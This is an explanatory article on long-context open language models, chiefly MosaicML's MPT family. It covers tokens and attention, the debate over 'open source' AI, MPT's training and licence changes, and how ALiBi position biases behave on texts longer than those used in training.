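# Long-context open language models: MPT, Falcon and their successors in research and specialist work

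## What a context window is and what it means for a model to be open

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most developers of the strongest models keep them on their own servers, but some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. In May 2023 the American company MosaicML began releasing a family of downloadable models called MPT (short for MosaicML Pretrained Transformer). Databricks, which bought MosaicML later that year, reports in *Introducing MPT-7B* that one of these models processed the full text of *The Great Gatsby*, about 68,000 tokens, and wrote an epilogue to it. Other downloadable models of the time were limited to two to four thousand tokens.

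How much text a model accepts and how much of the model other people can obtain are separate properties, and the demonstration combined them.

### Predicting the next token

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. *Gatsby* has roughly 50,000 words, so MPT needed about four tokens for every three words. Other languages can need more tokens per word. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The same token limit can therefore allow much less German text than English.

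Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The model writes an epilogue the same way, with each new token depending on all the text before it, including what the model has already written.

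The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. MPT-7B, the first model in the family, has 6.7 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, a training program runs the model over text (a trillion tokens for MPT-7B) and compares each prediction with the token that follows. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. If the right token is "all", at 0.44, the penalty is 0.82, and if it is "that", at 0.08, the penalty is 2.53. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to the next batch of text.

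During this process the model learns facts that nobody entered by hand, because some tokens are hard to predict without them. The text "'A Room of One's Own' was written by" should continue with "Virginia Woolf", and a model can keep its penalty low on sentences like that only if its weights somehow encode the name.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It produces a derived model, which is any model made by changing the weights of another, called the base model. MosaicML pretrained MPT-7B only to continue text, so it might respond to a question with another question. The company then fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of example requests and responses to make MPT-7B-Instruct, which treats its input as an instruction to follow. For example, it can convert data from one file format to another when asked. Pretraining cost about $200,000, while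 each fine-tuned version cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, which largely explains why derived models are so common.

### Attention and word order

MPT is a transformer, the standard design for language models. The central operation in a transformer is attention, which lets the model use words from far back in the text. The model needs this to connect "he" on one page to a name on the page before.

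It works by weighted comparison. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and computes three further vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the model multiplies that token's query with the key of each token up to and including itself, which gives a score for each pair:

score = (query · key) / √*d*

where *d* is the length of the vectors. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally it adds up the value vectors in those proportions. A token with a high score contributes a lot to the result and a token with a low score hardly anything. The model does this many times over, in layers, and training settles what counts as a good match.

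The model compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length. This gave early developers good reason to keep inputs short. A text of 2,048 tokens needs about 2.1 million comparisons each time the model performs the operation. *Gatsby*, 33 times as long, needs about 2.3 billion, or 1,100 times as many.

The formula also contains no term for position. If "dog" and "man" are swapped in "The dog bit the man, who", a single attention step gives the same result for "who", because the same query is compared with the same keys and the same values go into the sum. Stacked layers recover some order indirectly, because each token has access only to the ones before it, but designers usually add an explicit position signal. MPT uses attention with linear biases (ALiBi), which marks position by lowering attention scores in proportion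 to distance. Many later models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares. The choice matters for long texts because a signal that works over the first two thousand positions may fail at position sixty thousand.

Other designs track token order without positional encodings. *Introducing Olmicro* describes one such design, used in a set of small models from the non-profit research institute Ai2. Four-fifths of the layers are recurrent, meaning they process tokens one after another, so the order of the tokens affects the result.

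### The context window

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, including both input and output. Output counts because the model adds each token it writes to the text it uses to predict the next one. Several proprietary models now have windows of a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* estimates at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

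Users cannot fill the whole window with their own documents. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for software developers, lists what counts against the limit: the standing instructions that a product adds, all earlier turns of the conversation, search results, images, and the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens and can write up to 128,000 in one reply, so leaving room for the longest reply limits the input to about 872,000. If the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's service returns an error. Chat products often avoid this error by having the model summarise the conversation so far and continuing from the summary, which may omit details.

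The text in a context window is separate from what the model learned in training. Reading a document does not change the model's weights, so the text affects only the request that contains it, and an application must send it again for the model to use it in a later request. It is easy to confuse the two sources when judging a model's output. A model pretrained on a trillion tokens has almost certainly seen essays and reviews about The Great Gatsby, if not the novel itself. If it is given the novel and writes a fitting epilogue, that is weak evidence that it used all 68,000 tokens of the text. An unpublished contract or a patient's file is a better test, because any particulars the model gets right must come from the window or from a guess.

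A model also does not necessarily make good use of the text it accepts. Anthropic warns customers that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot". The size of the fall varies greatly between models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a test in which models had to find several facts planted in a million tokens of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both accepted the full input, but Gemini scored 89% and DeepSeek 41%. The effective context length, meaning the input length up to which a model still performs a given task to a stated standard, is more useful to someone with a real task than the context window that developers advertise.

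### What a developer can release

"Open" covers a range of practices because a model has several parts. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a classification scheme from the Linux Foundation, divides a release into more than a dozen components and matches them with suitable licences. Seven headings are enough for most purposes.

| Component | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it |
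| Inference code | Turn the weights into a working program that takes in text and writes tokens |
| Training code | See the exact procedure and settings, and repeat them |
| Training data | Search what the model learned from, or retrain with something left out |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Compare copies of the weights from different stages of training, to trace when an ability or a bias appeared |
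| Documentation | Read what the developer intended, measured and warned about |
| Licence | Know whether they may use, change, sell or pass on the rest |

Code has had standard licences for decades, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. A developer may publish weights under licence terms that a court would not enforce, and few of these terms have been litigated.

The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model through a product or a programming interface. Claude Fable 5.2 is a current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Customers can send it text and read the replies, but cannot inspect or copy its weights.

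An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, is an example. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) puts Moonshot's models in this group along with those of DeepSeek and Alibaba. People with the necessary hardware can run a downloaded model without sending their documents to anyone, and its developer cannot take their copy back.

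A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. One example is Olmicro, which Ai2 published in five sizes in November 2026, along with the data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. It is tiny by current standards. The largest version has 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), while the biggest models have trillions.

These extra components allow experiments that weights alone do not. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes researchers who inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, an earlier Ai2 model, and then observed how the model memorised and forgot it. Many releases fall between the definitions. Lambert's example is Nvidia's Nemotron family, which comes with much, but not all, of its training data.

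### The dispute over "open source"

Many developers call a model "open source" when they have published its weights under a permissive licence, one that lets people use, alter and sell the model with few conditions. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, objects to this usage. Version 1.0 of its AI definition, from 2024, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Under this definition, weights published without the code and data information do not qualify even as "open source weights".

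The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reasons from software, where open source means that users may use, study, modify and share a program. They can do so only if they have the program in the form a programmer would choose for changing it. OSI holds that weights alone fall short of this because they let people run and adjust a model but give only limited help in finding out why it produced a certain answer. It adds that without the training code or checkpoints, auditors cannot retrace the model's development to find where a bias came in.

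Defenders of the looser usage reply that people modify models successfully without any of this. According to a presentation from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for organisations that manage open-source software, developers have made thousands of derivatives of Llama, Meta's open-weight family, adding new capabilities without the original training code. None of the top commercial releases, according to the same presentation, would meet OSI's definition. Another argument is that retraining a large model from scratch is so much more expensive than fine-tuning it that anyone who wants to change a model will start from the weights, so the weights are the form OSI should ask for.

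That is a good argument about modifying a model, but a much weaker one about studying it, because researchers can fine-tune a model successfully without learning anything about what the original data contained.

Other critics think OSI conceded too much. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argues that the training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that the law often permits training on data, such as medical records, but not sharing it. OSI therefore requires developers to share the data they can, state where others can get public or purchasable data, and describe the rest in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset with the same structure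 from its own patients. OSI thinks that requiring developers to share everything would confine open-source AI to a small niche. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, objects to having a single standard and told ITPro, for *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, that OSI should describe a spectrum instead.

Practice has not followed OSI's definition so far. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none with the account of the data that OSI requires. Mozilla uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it states otherwise. In November 2026 OSI announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) that it had held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future.

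"Open-weight" and "fully open" are safer terms because a person can check a download page for what each one requires. Neither means the same as OSI's "open source". A model trained partly on private patient records could satisfy OSI if its developer described the records in enough detail, but it would not be fully open, because the records are not published. A model published with all its data and code under a licence that forbids commercial use would be fully open but fail OSI's test.

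## How MPT was trained, extended and released

MosaicML released MPT-7B on 5 May 2023 as a base model with three fine-tuned versions: Instruct for following instructions, Chat for conversation and StoryWriter for long fiction. All four came from the same pretraining run, which used text cut into pieces of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. A much shorter stage of training afterwards enabled StoryWriter to accept a whole novel.

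### Pretraining MPT-7B

MosaicML drew the training text from ten existing collections. Its *MPT-7B*, the model's descriptive page (or model card) on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists their proportions. Three collections of web pages supplied 73% of the tokens, and program code supplied 10%. The rest came from Wikipedia (4%), Markdown text files (3.5%), academic papers (3.3%), books (3%), arXiv preprints (1.9%) and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (1.4%).

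These shares are not proportional to the sizes of the collections. Training went through the English Wikipedia text about eight times but used only a ninth of the largest web crawl. MosaicML also filtered some of the collections. In the one that supplied the most tokens, it kept only documents of 200 to 50,000 words, partly to raise their average length. Databricks reports that MosaicML's internal experiments suggested code could make up a fifth of the data without harming results on ordinary language, but MosaicML settled on a tenth.

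Raising the average length did little to teach the model about long documents, because no training example exceeded 2,048 tokens. The program fitted as many pieces of text from one collection as it could into each example, so an example could hold several unrelated documents. Each training step used 1,760 examples, or about 3.6 million tokens, so the full trillion tokens took roughly 277,000 steps.

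The run used 440 Nvidia A100 processors for 9.5 days, or about 100,000 processor-hours. At MosaicML's price of $2 an hour, that gives the advertised cost of $200,000. This figure covers only the computing for one successful run, not salaries, data preparation or any earlier experiments, so another company starting from nothing would have spent more.

Four hardware failures interrupted the run. Each time, MosaicML's software detected the fault, paused training, isolated the broken machines and resumed without human help. The company also reported that the run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error that can ruin training. It partly credited ALiBi, which it had found to make training more stable, apart from any benefit for long texts.

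MosaicML's main claim for the finished model was that it matched LLaMA-7B, from Meta's first Llama family, whose licence did not allow commercial use. MosaicML ran the comparison itself, on eleven public benchmarks and 2,117 *Jeopardy!* questions it had selected. Each model scored highest on six of the twelve tasks. All the models were tested with the same software, without worked examples or prompts tuned to any of them, and MosaicML published the software so that others could repeat the test. However, the even split depends on the choice of tasks, and MosaicML, which chose them, had a commercial interest in the result.

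The tasks were also short. Most were single questions about science, trivia or everyday situations, and the longer ones included a passage of a few hundred words. A good score on them is no evidence that a model can use a long document.

### StoryWriter and *The Great Gatsby*

MosaicML made StoryWriter by continuing to train the finished base model on next-token prediction for 2,500 steps, using 65,000-token extracts from novels and stories. The extracts came from Books3, a book collection that later became the subject of a lawsuit. ALiBi made the move to longer text simple because it gives an adjustment for any distance between two tokens.

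MosaicML then ran the model on inputs longer than its training extracts, a practice called extrapolation. *The Great Gatsby* was only slightly longer than those extracts, but the longest test reached 84,000 tokens. At the time, OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4 accepted 8,000 tokens, or 32,000 in a special version.

StoryWriter read the novel in about 20 seconds, or 150,000 words a minute. It wrote at about 105 words a minute, so a 500-word epilogue would have taken nearly five minutes. Reading is faster because the whole input is available from the start, so the processors can work on many tokens at once. When writing, the model has to generate each token before it can start the next.

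Published accounts differ on the hardware used for long outputs. The MPT-7B card mentions outputs of up to 80,000 tokens on a single 80-gigabyte A100. StoryWriter's own card, republished by TehVenom (2023) as *MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+*, gives 84,000 tokens on a server with eight of them. MosaicML offered online demonstrations of Instruct and Chat, but Frankle (2023), announcing the release for the company, told readers they would have to download StoryWriter because it needed bigger processors.

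For the epilogue, MosaicML gave the model the full novel followed by the word "Epilogue", let it continue, and published one of several results. The demonstration showed that the model could run at that length and still produce readable prose, but it did not measure comprehension. MosaicML asked no questions about the plot and did not compare the epilogue with one written from the last chapter alone, which might have been just as good.

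### A cheaper route to 8,000 tokens

MosaicML's next model, released on 22 June 2023, had 30 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens. According to Databricks' *MPT-30B*, MosaicML trained it on one trillion tokens in sequences of about 2,000, then on 50 billion in sequences of about 8,000. The longer sequences made up just under 5% of the training tokens.

The two-stage recipe saved computation in attention, which compares each token with those before it. On average, a token has about 1,000 others before it in a sequence of 2,048 tokens and about 4,100 in a sequence of 8,192. Training at the longer length throughout would therefore have required four times as many comparisons as training at the shorter one, but the long stage added only about a fifth to the comparisons of the short stage. Much of a model's other arithmetic takes the same computation per token at any length, so the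 overall saving was smaller than these ratios suggest.

Long training sequences are of little use if they are filled with short documents, because a model gains nothing from looking back at an unrelated web page. For the long-sequence stage, MosaicML therefore extracted every sequence of at least 4,096 tokens from its ten collections and combined these with a mix much like the original, but with two and a half times the share of code.

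MosaicML also considered length when choosing the fine-tuning data for MPT-30B-Instruct. According to its *MPT-30B-Instruct* (2023), about three quarters of the tokens came from four datasets of questions or summaries based on long articles, research papers, film plots and television transcripts. The full dataset had only 44 million tokens, and fine-tuning took eight hours on 72 processors.

In July MosaicML applied a heavier version of the method to its smaller model, training MPT-7B on a further 500 billion tokens in sequences of up to 8,192 tokens to make MPT-7B-8K. According to MosaicML's *mpt-7b-8k*, the data consisted of 80 billion tokens from documents longer than 4,096 tokens and 120 billion from documents of ordinary lengths, all used two and a half times.

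Selecting training documents for length also changed their subject matter. Books, academic papers and preprints made up 8% of the original training data and 15% of the new data, while the share of one of the web collections fell from 30% to 15.5%. If MPT-7B-8K does better than MPT-7B on research papers, its longer context may be only part of the reason. The model card repeats the hardware and training time of the original MPT-7B and doesn't give those for the extension.

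MosaicML reported extending StoryWriter from 65,000 tokens in training to 84,000 in use, and MPT-7B-8K from 8,192 to about 10,000. These gains of 20 to 30 per cent are more modest than "the elimination of context length limits" that its model cards credit to ALiBi. For much longer contexts, the MPT-7B-8K card recommends fine-tuning on a few million more tokens. In practice, MosaicML trained at or near the target length each time it wanted a longer context.

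### Licences that followed the data, and then changed

The versions had different licences, mostly because of their fine-tuning data. The base models used Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and lets people release altered versions on other terms. The Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA also allows commercial use, but anyone who shares an altered version must keep the same licence. CC BY-NC-SA adds a ban on commercial use.

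| Version | Fine-tuning data | Licence at release | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B and MPT-30B | None | Apache 2.0 | None |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | Databricks' Dolly-15k and part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | CC BY-SA 3.0 | Apache 2.0 from early 2024 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | The same sources, plus mathematics, database and long-document tasks | CC BY-SA 3.0 | Apache 2.0, probably from 15 January 2024 |
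| MPT-7B-Chat and MPT-30B-Chat | Collections of chat data | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | None |
| StoryWriter | Fiction from Books3 | Apache 2.0 | Non-commercial for part of 6 May 2023, then Apache 2.0 again |

MosaicML wanted businesses to be able to use the Instruct version, so it used Dolly's data, whose licence allowed this, and added Anthropic's data to get more examples on compatible terms. Willison (2023) noted in *5th May 2023*, on the day of release, that the Chat version's training data included material from OpenAI. MosaicML restricted that version to non-commercial use.

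Published descriptions of Instruct give different licences because MosaicML changed the licence without changing the "model date" on the card. On release day a user, ronitHF (2023), in *Update README.md*, had the card corrected to CC BY-SA 3.0. (README.md is the file that holds the card.) Months later an employee, sam-mosaic, in *Update README.md*, replaced that with Apache 2.0 on the base model's card. The edits just before and after that one in MosaicML's *Commit History* date from 13 January and 7 February 2024. MPT-30B-Instruct's licence also changed, from CC BY-SA 3.0 in Databricks' launch post to Apache 2.0 on the later card. That change probably happened on 15 January 2024, the date of the card's last edit in MosaicML's *Commit History* (2023).

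None of these edits comes with a reason. One possible explanation is that Databricks owned MosaicML by then and could license its own dataset, Dolly-15k, on any terms it liked, although MPT-30B-Instruct also used data from several other sources.

On 6 May, the day after StoryWriter's release, MosaicML's chief scientist Jonathan Frankle changed its licence twice. Posting as jfrankle, he first replaced Apache 2.0 with a non-commercial licence in *Update README.md*. He explained the change in MosaicML's *Commit History* as "our desire that this model not be used commercially". He then restored Apache 2.0, and in the same edit deleted the words "commercial use permitted" throughout the MPT-7B card and advised readers to consult a lawyer before using the model commercially.

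One user, alexjc, found the arrangement inconsistent, pointing out in *Ethical Issue* that MosaicML offered the base model for commercial use even though it had also been trained on copyrighted works. The user asked what rule decided when a dataset's terms apply to a model trained on it. MosaicML replied that licensing decisions are not legal advice and that users should see a lawyer, which did not answer the question. Its decisions suggest that it generally respected dataset makers' written conditions but did not treat a lack of permission from authors as a restriction, except during the few hours when StoryWriter was non-commercial.

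*The license of this model doesn't seem to be valid* raised another, more technical objection. It argued that Apache 2.0 had never taken effect because MosaicML had named the licence on the model's page without including its text. According to its *Commit History* (2024), MosaicML added a licence file to the MPT-30B-Instruct page in March 2024. A company building on MPT would benefit from keeping a dated copy of the model card and licence with the weights.

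### What others built, and what MosaicML was selling

By the time MPT-30B appeared, seven weeks after the first release, people had downloaded the MPT-7B models more than three million times. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system can fetch the same files repeatedly, but other developers also built on the models. Databricks lists three examples: LLaVA-MPT, which added image interpretation; GPT4All, which used MPT in a chatbot that ran on a laptop; and the GGML project, which adapted MPT to ordinary processors and Apple's chips.

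The laptop versions depended on compression, which stores the weights less precisely to make the file much smaller, usually with some loss of quality. Each weight normally takes up 16 bits, so MPT-30B needs about 60 gigabytes, and MosaicML had chosen its size to fit on one large data-centre processor. The programmer Simon Willison, in *abacaj/mpt-30B-inference*, ran a 19-gigabyte version, or about five bits per weight, on a MacBook Pro. It took a few seconds to start generating text. OpenVINO's *mpt-7b-int4-ov*, a four-bit copy of MPT-7B, takes up 3.54 gigabytes instead of about 13.

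Standard software was slower to support MPT. At first, anyone loading MPT through Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library, had to let it download and run MosaicML's own code, which a cautious organisation might refuse to do. Hugging Face's *MPT* dates built-in support to 25 July 2023. The developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, added MPT to their list of supported models in October, after Galunid (2023) proposed the change in *Add MPT model to supported models in README.md*.

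MosaicML could afford to give the models away because it made its money by training models for other companies. In the launch post, it asked readers to "think of MPT-7B as a demonstration" of what a small team could do in a few weeks with the tools its customers used. The post names the programming company Replit as one of those customers and links to a sign-up page. Willison, writing from outside the company, also concluded that MosaicML was releasing the models mainly to advertise its training service.

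The company also published LLM Foundry, the code it used to train, fine-tune and evaluate MPT. A hospital or law firm could use it to fine-tune MPT on its own documents and its own machines. Large runs were more convenient on MosaicML's paid platform, which alone included the tools that had detected the four hardware failures and restarted the job, as well as the company's most up-to-date training recipes. MosaicML charged for processor time, and separately for access to Instruct models running on its own servers. A customer who fine-tuned MPT-30B on the platform could expect to pay as little as a few hundred dollars and would own the resulting weights.

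Releasing free models helped MosaicML's business because customers had to train them further before they were useful, and MosaicML sold that training. The MPT-7B model card warns against deploying the base model without fine-tuning.

### After the purchase

The advertising seems to have worked. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, agreed to buy MosaicML within days of MPT-30B's release. Willison (2023), in *30th June 2023*, gives the price as $1.3 billion, about 6,500 times the advertised computing cost of MPT-7B. Databricks was buying a team and a training platform more than a particular model. In March 2024 it released a larger open-weight model, DBRX, under its own name and did not continue the MPT series.

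MPT is now mainly of historical interest. Curiosity, an online catalogue of models, describes the project as mostly superseded by DBRX and advises against MPT-30B for new work. It still suggests uses such as baselines for research papers, teaching, and specialised fine-tuning where someone wants old but stable weights.

The original downloads have also become harder to find. In September 2026, MosaicML's Hugging Face page listed no MPT models and gave no explanation. The five models it did list were all versions of MosaicBERT, an earlier and much smaller design. The Transformers documentation still included MPT in 2026, so people who kept the weights can still run them with current software.

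Apache 2.0 allows anyone to redistribute the models it covers, and other users have put copies of MPT on Hugging Face. TehVenom's copy of StoryWriter still has the model card from release day, which includes the words "commercial use permitted" that MosaicML deleted a day later. Researchers who want to repeat an old MPT experiment may have to rely on such copies, and should check the files against any record of the originals they can find.

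## How ALiBi handles text longer than a model was trained on

The attention formula works on inputs of any length, so a model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens can in principle accept longer ones. But its predictions often get much worse soon after the 2,048th token, usually because of how the model represents each token's position.

### Why position vectors fail

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used learned position vectors. Each position in the input has its own vector, which the model adds to the vector of the token there. Training adjusts these position vectors along with the other weights. A model trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens therefore has 2,048 position vectors and none for position 2,049. An engineer could add one, but its values would be arbitrary because no training example reached that position.

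The first transformer, from 2017, computed its position vectors from sine and cosine waves. This formula gives a vector for any position, and its inventors speculated that the model might work on texts longer than those in training. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) tested that idea using perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, using the same −log *p* penalty as in training, so lower is better. If two successive tokens have penalties of 0.82 and 2.53, the average is 1.67 and the perplexity is 5.3. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.3 equally likely tokens.

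A model with sine-wave position vectors, trained on 512 tokens of Wikipedia at a time, had a perplexity of 20.05 on inputs of that length. Adding up to 50 tokens did not make it worse, but the perplexity was 43.5 at about twice the training length and 406 at 15,512 tokens. The formula supplied vectors for the new positions, but the model had not been trained to use them.

### The ALiBi rule

ALiBi has no position vectors. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

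score = (query · key) / √*d* − *m*(*i* − *j*)

Here *i* is the position of the token being updated, *j* is the position of the earlier token and *m* is a fixed number called the slope. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own slope. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, down to 1/256. With *n* heads, the slope of head *k* is 2^(−8*k*/*n*), so a model with more heads has more slopes within roughly the same range.

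Press and colleagues chose these slopes after trying about ten sets by hand. They also tried letting training adjust the slopes, but those models did not extrapolate well. The fixed penalties add no measurable running time and very little memory.

In the head with slope 1/256, ALiBi subtracts 1,000/256, or about 3.9, from the score of a token 1,000 places back. Attention weights are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so this multiplies the token's weight by *e*^(−3.9), or about 0.02, relative to the current token's. If both tokens match the query equally well and no others count, the current token gets 98% of the attention and the distant one 2%. To get an equal share, the distant token would need a raw score about 3.9 higher.

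In the head with slope 1/2, the penalty lowers the same token's score by 500, so its weight is effectively zero. The table gives the factor by which the penalty multiplies a token's weight.

| Distance in tokens | Slope 1/2 | Slope 1/16 | Slope 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.002 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.02 |

Some heads therefore attend only to the last few words, while others cover several hundred tokens. If every earlier token matched equally well, even the head with the weakest penalty would give only about 0.03% of its attention to tokens more than 2,048 places back. Adding earlier text would then hardly change the result, which is why a model with ALiBi can take longer inputs and keep working much as it did in training. But it may make poor use of them, because it gets little information from distant text unless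 a very strong match overcomes the penalty or intermediate tokens pass the information from layer to layer.

### Slopes for a whole novel

MosaicML made the range of slopes adjustable through a setting called alibi_bias_max, which replaces the 8 in the slope formula. The published configuration for MPT-7B sets it to 8. The model has 32 heads per layer, so its slopes run from 0.84 down to 1/256.

With these slopes, ALiBi subtracts at least 254 from the attention score of a token 65,000 places back in every head. That multiplies the token's weight by about 10^(−110), so no realistic match could make up for it. A model with this setting could read *The Great Gatsby* and write an epilogue, but it could not attend directly to the opening chapter while writing. Information from that chapter could reach the epilogue only through the tokens in between.

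Setting alibi_bias_max to 16 would lower the gentlest slope to 1/65,536. The same token would then lose only 0.99 points in that head and keep 37% of its weight. Seven of the 32 heads in each layer would subtract fewer than 10 points at that distance. StoryWriter's model card lists the number of layers and heads and the sequence length but not this setting, which is in the configuration file supplied with the weights. The setting is worth checking before using StoryWriter to study long texts, because it largely determines whether the model can attend directly to earlier text across a whole book.

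### The 2021 experiments

Press and colleagues compared ALiBi with three other methods, including rotary position embedding and the method from Google's T5 model, in a 247-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Like ALiBi, the T5 method adds a number to each attention score according to distance, but its numbers are learned in training. This table shows perplexities for models trained on 512 tokens at a time.

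| Position method | 512 tokens | 1,012 tokens | 2,512 tokens | 12,512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 20.05 | 43.54 | 132.41 | 373.17 |
| Rotary | 20.07 | 21.37 | 31.58 | 69.70 |
| T5 | 19.65 | 18.79 | 20.41 | 64.94 |
| ALiBi | 19.73 | 18.73 | 18.41 | 18.31 |

Only the ALiBi model was still improving at 24 times its training length. On inputs of 3,072 tokens, it scored 18.40, better than the 18.67 of a sine-wave model trained at that full length, and it trained 1.84 times as fast.

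The advantage was smaller in a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on far more text. An ALiBi model trained on 1,024 tokens did best at about twice that length, with a perplexity of 8.92 on 2,048 tokens. A sine-wave model trained on 2,048 tokens reached 9.01 in the same computing time, but 8.83 after the same number of training steps. At this scale, ALiBi made training about 11% faster and reduced memory use by 11%, with little or no loss of quality.

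Press and colleagues found that perplexity probably did not fall because the model was using the extra text. They had cut the test text into separate pieces, and a model has almost no context for predicting the first few tokens of a piece. In pieces of 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the predictions have 100 tokens of context or fewer, compared with a twentieth in pieces of 2,000. Longer pieces therefore improve the average even if the model ignores everything beyond the last few hundred tokens.

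To remove this effect, the researchers moved the window forward one token at a time, so that each prediction had as much preceding text as the window allowed. The ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens then had a perplexity of 17.98 with a 512-token window, 17.92 with 1,024 and 18.30 with 3,072. Wikipedia articles in the collection averaged about 3,600 tokens, so there was often relevant earlier text to use, but six times as much context gave no improvement. ALiBi did prevent the breakdown seen in the sine-wave model, whose perplexity rose from 18.35 to 360 in the same test.

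### Tests of MPT beyond its training length

MPT was much larger than these models but turned out to be less tolerant of longer inputs. In *Position Interpolation Improves ALiBi Extrapolation*, Al-Khateeb, Dey and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of MPT on ten documents from a collection of mathematical texts. The researchers worked at Cerebras, an AI chip maker that had trained its own ALiBi model. They measured perplexity separately at each position, which reveals a failure more clearly than an average over the whole input. In a 3,000-token text, two thirds of the tokens still lie within MPT-7B's training length, so an average would obscure worse results on the rest.

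MPT-7B, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, kept its perplexity low up to about 2,500 to 3,000 tokens. MPT-7B-8K, trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, kept its perplexity low up to between 9,000 and 10,000. By this measure, the models' effective context lengths were at most about one and a half times their training lengths, compared with at least 24 times for the small Wikipedia model.

The result for the 8K model agrees with MosaicML's own figure, but the company's advice on the original MPT-7B was too optimistic. In the model card, MosaicML tells users they can raise the maximum length when running the model and gives 4,096 tokens as an example. The Cerebras researchers found that the model's predictions started getting worse well before that length.

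A more extreme example is the sample code on StoryWriter's card, which raises the maximum to 83,968 tokens but loads the original MPT-7B instead of StoryWriter. A user who copied it would be running MPT-7B at 41 times its training length. The software would accept the input because the setting controls only the maximum input length.

Neither set of experiments explains why the small models extrapolated so much further than MPT. Al-Khateeb and colleagues mention an earlier Cerebras model that also extrapolated only about 12% beyond its training length. They describe it as over-trained, meaning that it had seen more text than is the most efficient use of computing for its size. MPT-7B had seen about 150 tokens per parameter, so it was probably over-trained too, but these studies did not vary the amount of training to test whether that was the cause.

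### Why a model can predict well and still miss a fact

Perplexity averages over every token, and nearby words are enough to predict most of them. Suppose a model reads a 10,000-token document with an average penalty of 2.00, a perplexity of 7.39. Five of the tokens repeat a password from the first page. If the model loses access to that page, the probability it gives each of those tokens might fall from nearly 100% to 0.001%, adding 11.5 to each penalty. The average would rise only to 2.006 and the perplexity to 7.43. That change would be hard to see on a graph, but a user who asked for the password would get a wrong answer.

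Researchers use passkey tests, in which a model must retrieve a random password hidden in a long text. In *Mesa-Extrapolation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran one on MPT-7B and several models with rotary embeddings, including members of the LLaMA family. They started with texts of 1,024 tokens and added 1,024 tokens at each step, using 100 texts per length and placing the password at a random position.

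Ma and colleagues also applied techniques that extend a model's range without more training. ReRoPE caps the distance between tokens, so that a token 5,000 places back might count as 512 places back and every distance stays within the range used in training. Mesa-Extrapolation, their own technique, compresses large distances instead of capping them. With either technique, the LLaMA models continued to find the password well beyond their training length. On MPT-7B, both techniques became less accurate once the text passed the training length. Ma and colleagues suspect that MPT uses an approximate form of ALiBi that does not work with rearranged distances.

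Their study also shows directly that a model can have low perplexity and poor recall. LM-Infinite, a technique that discards part of a long input, did badly on the passkey test, presumably because the password was often in the discarded part. It still kept perplexity low on ordinary text, where the model could predict the next word well without much of the document. On one LLaMA-based model, it kept perplexity marginally lower than the other techniques did.

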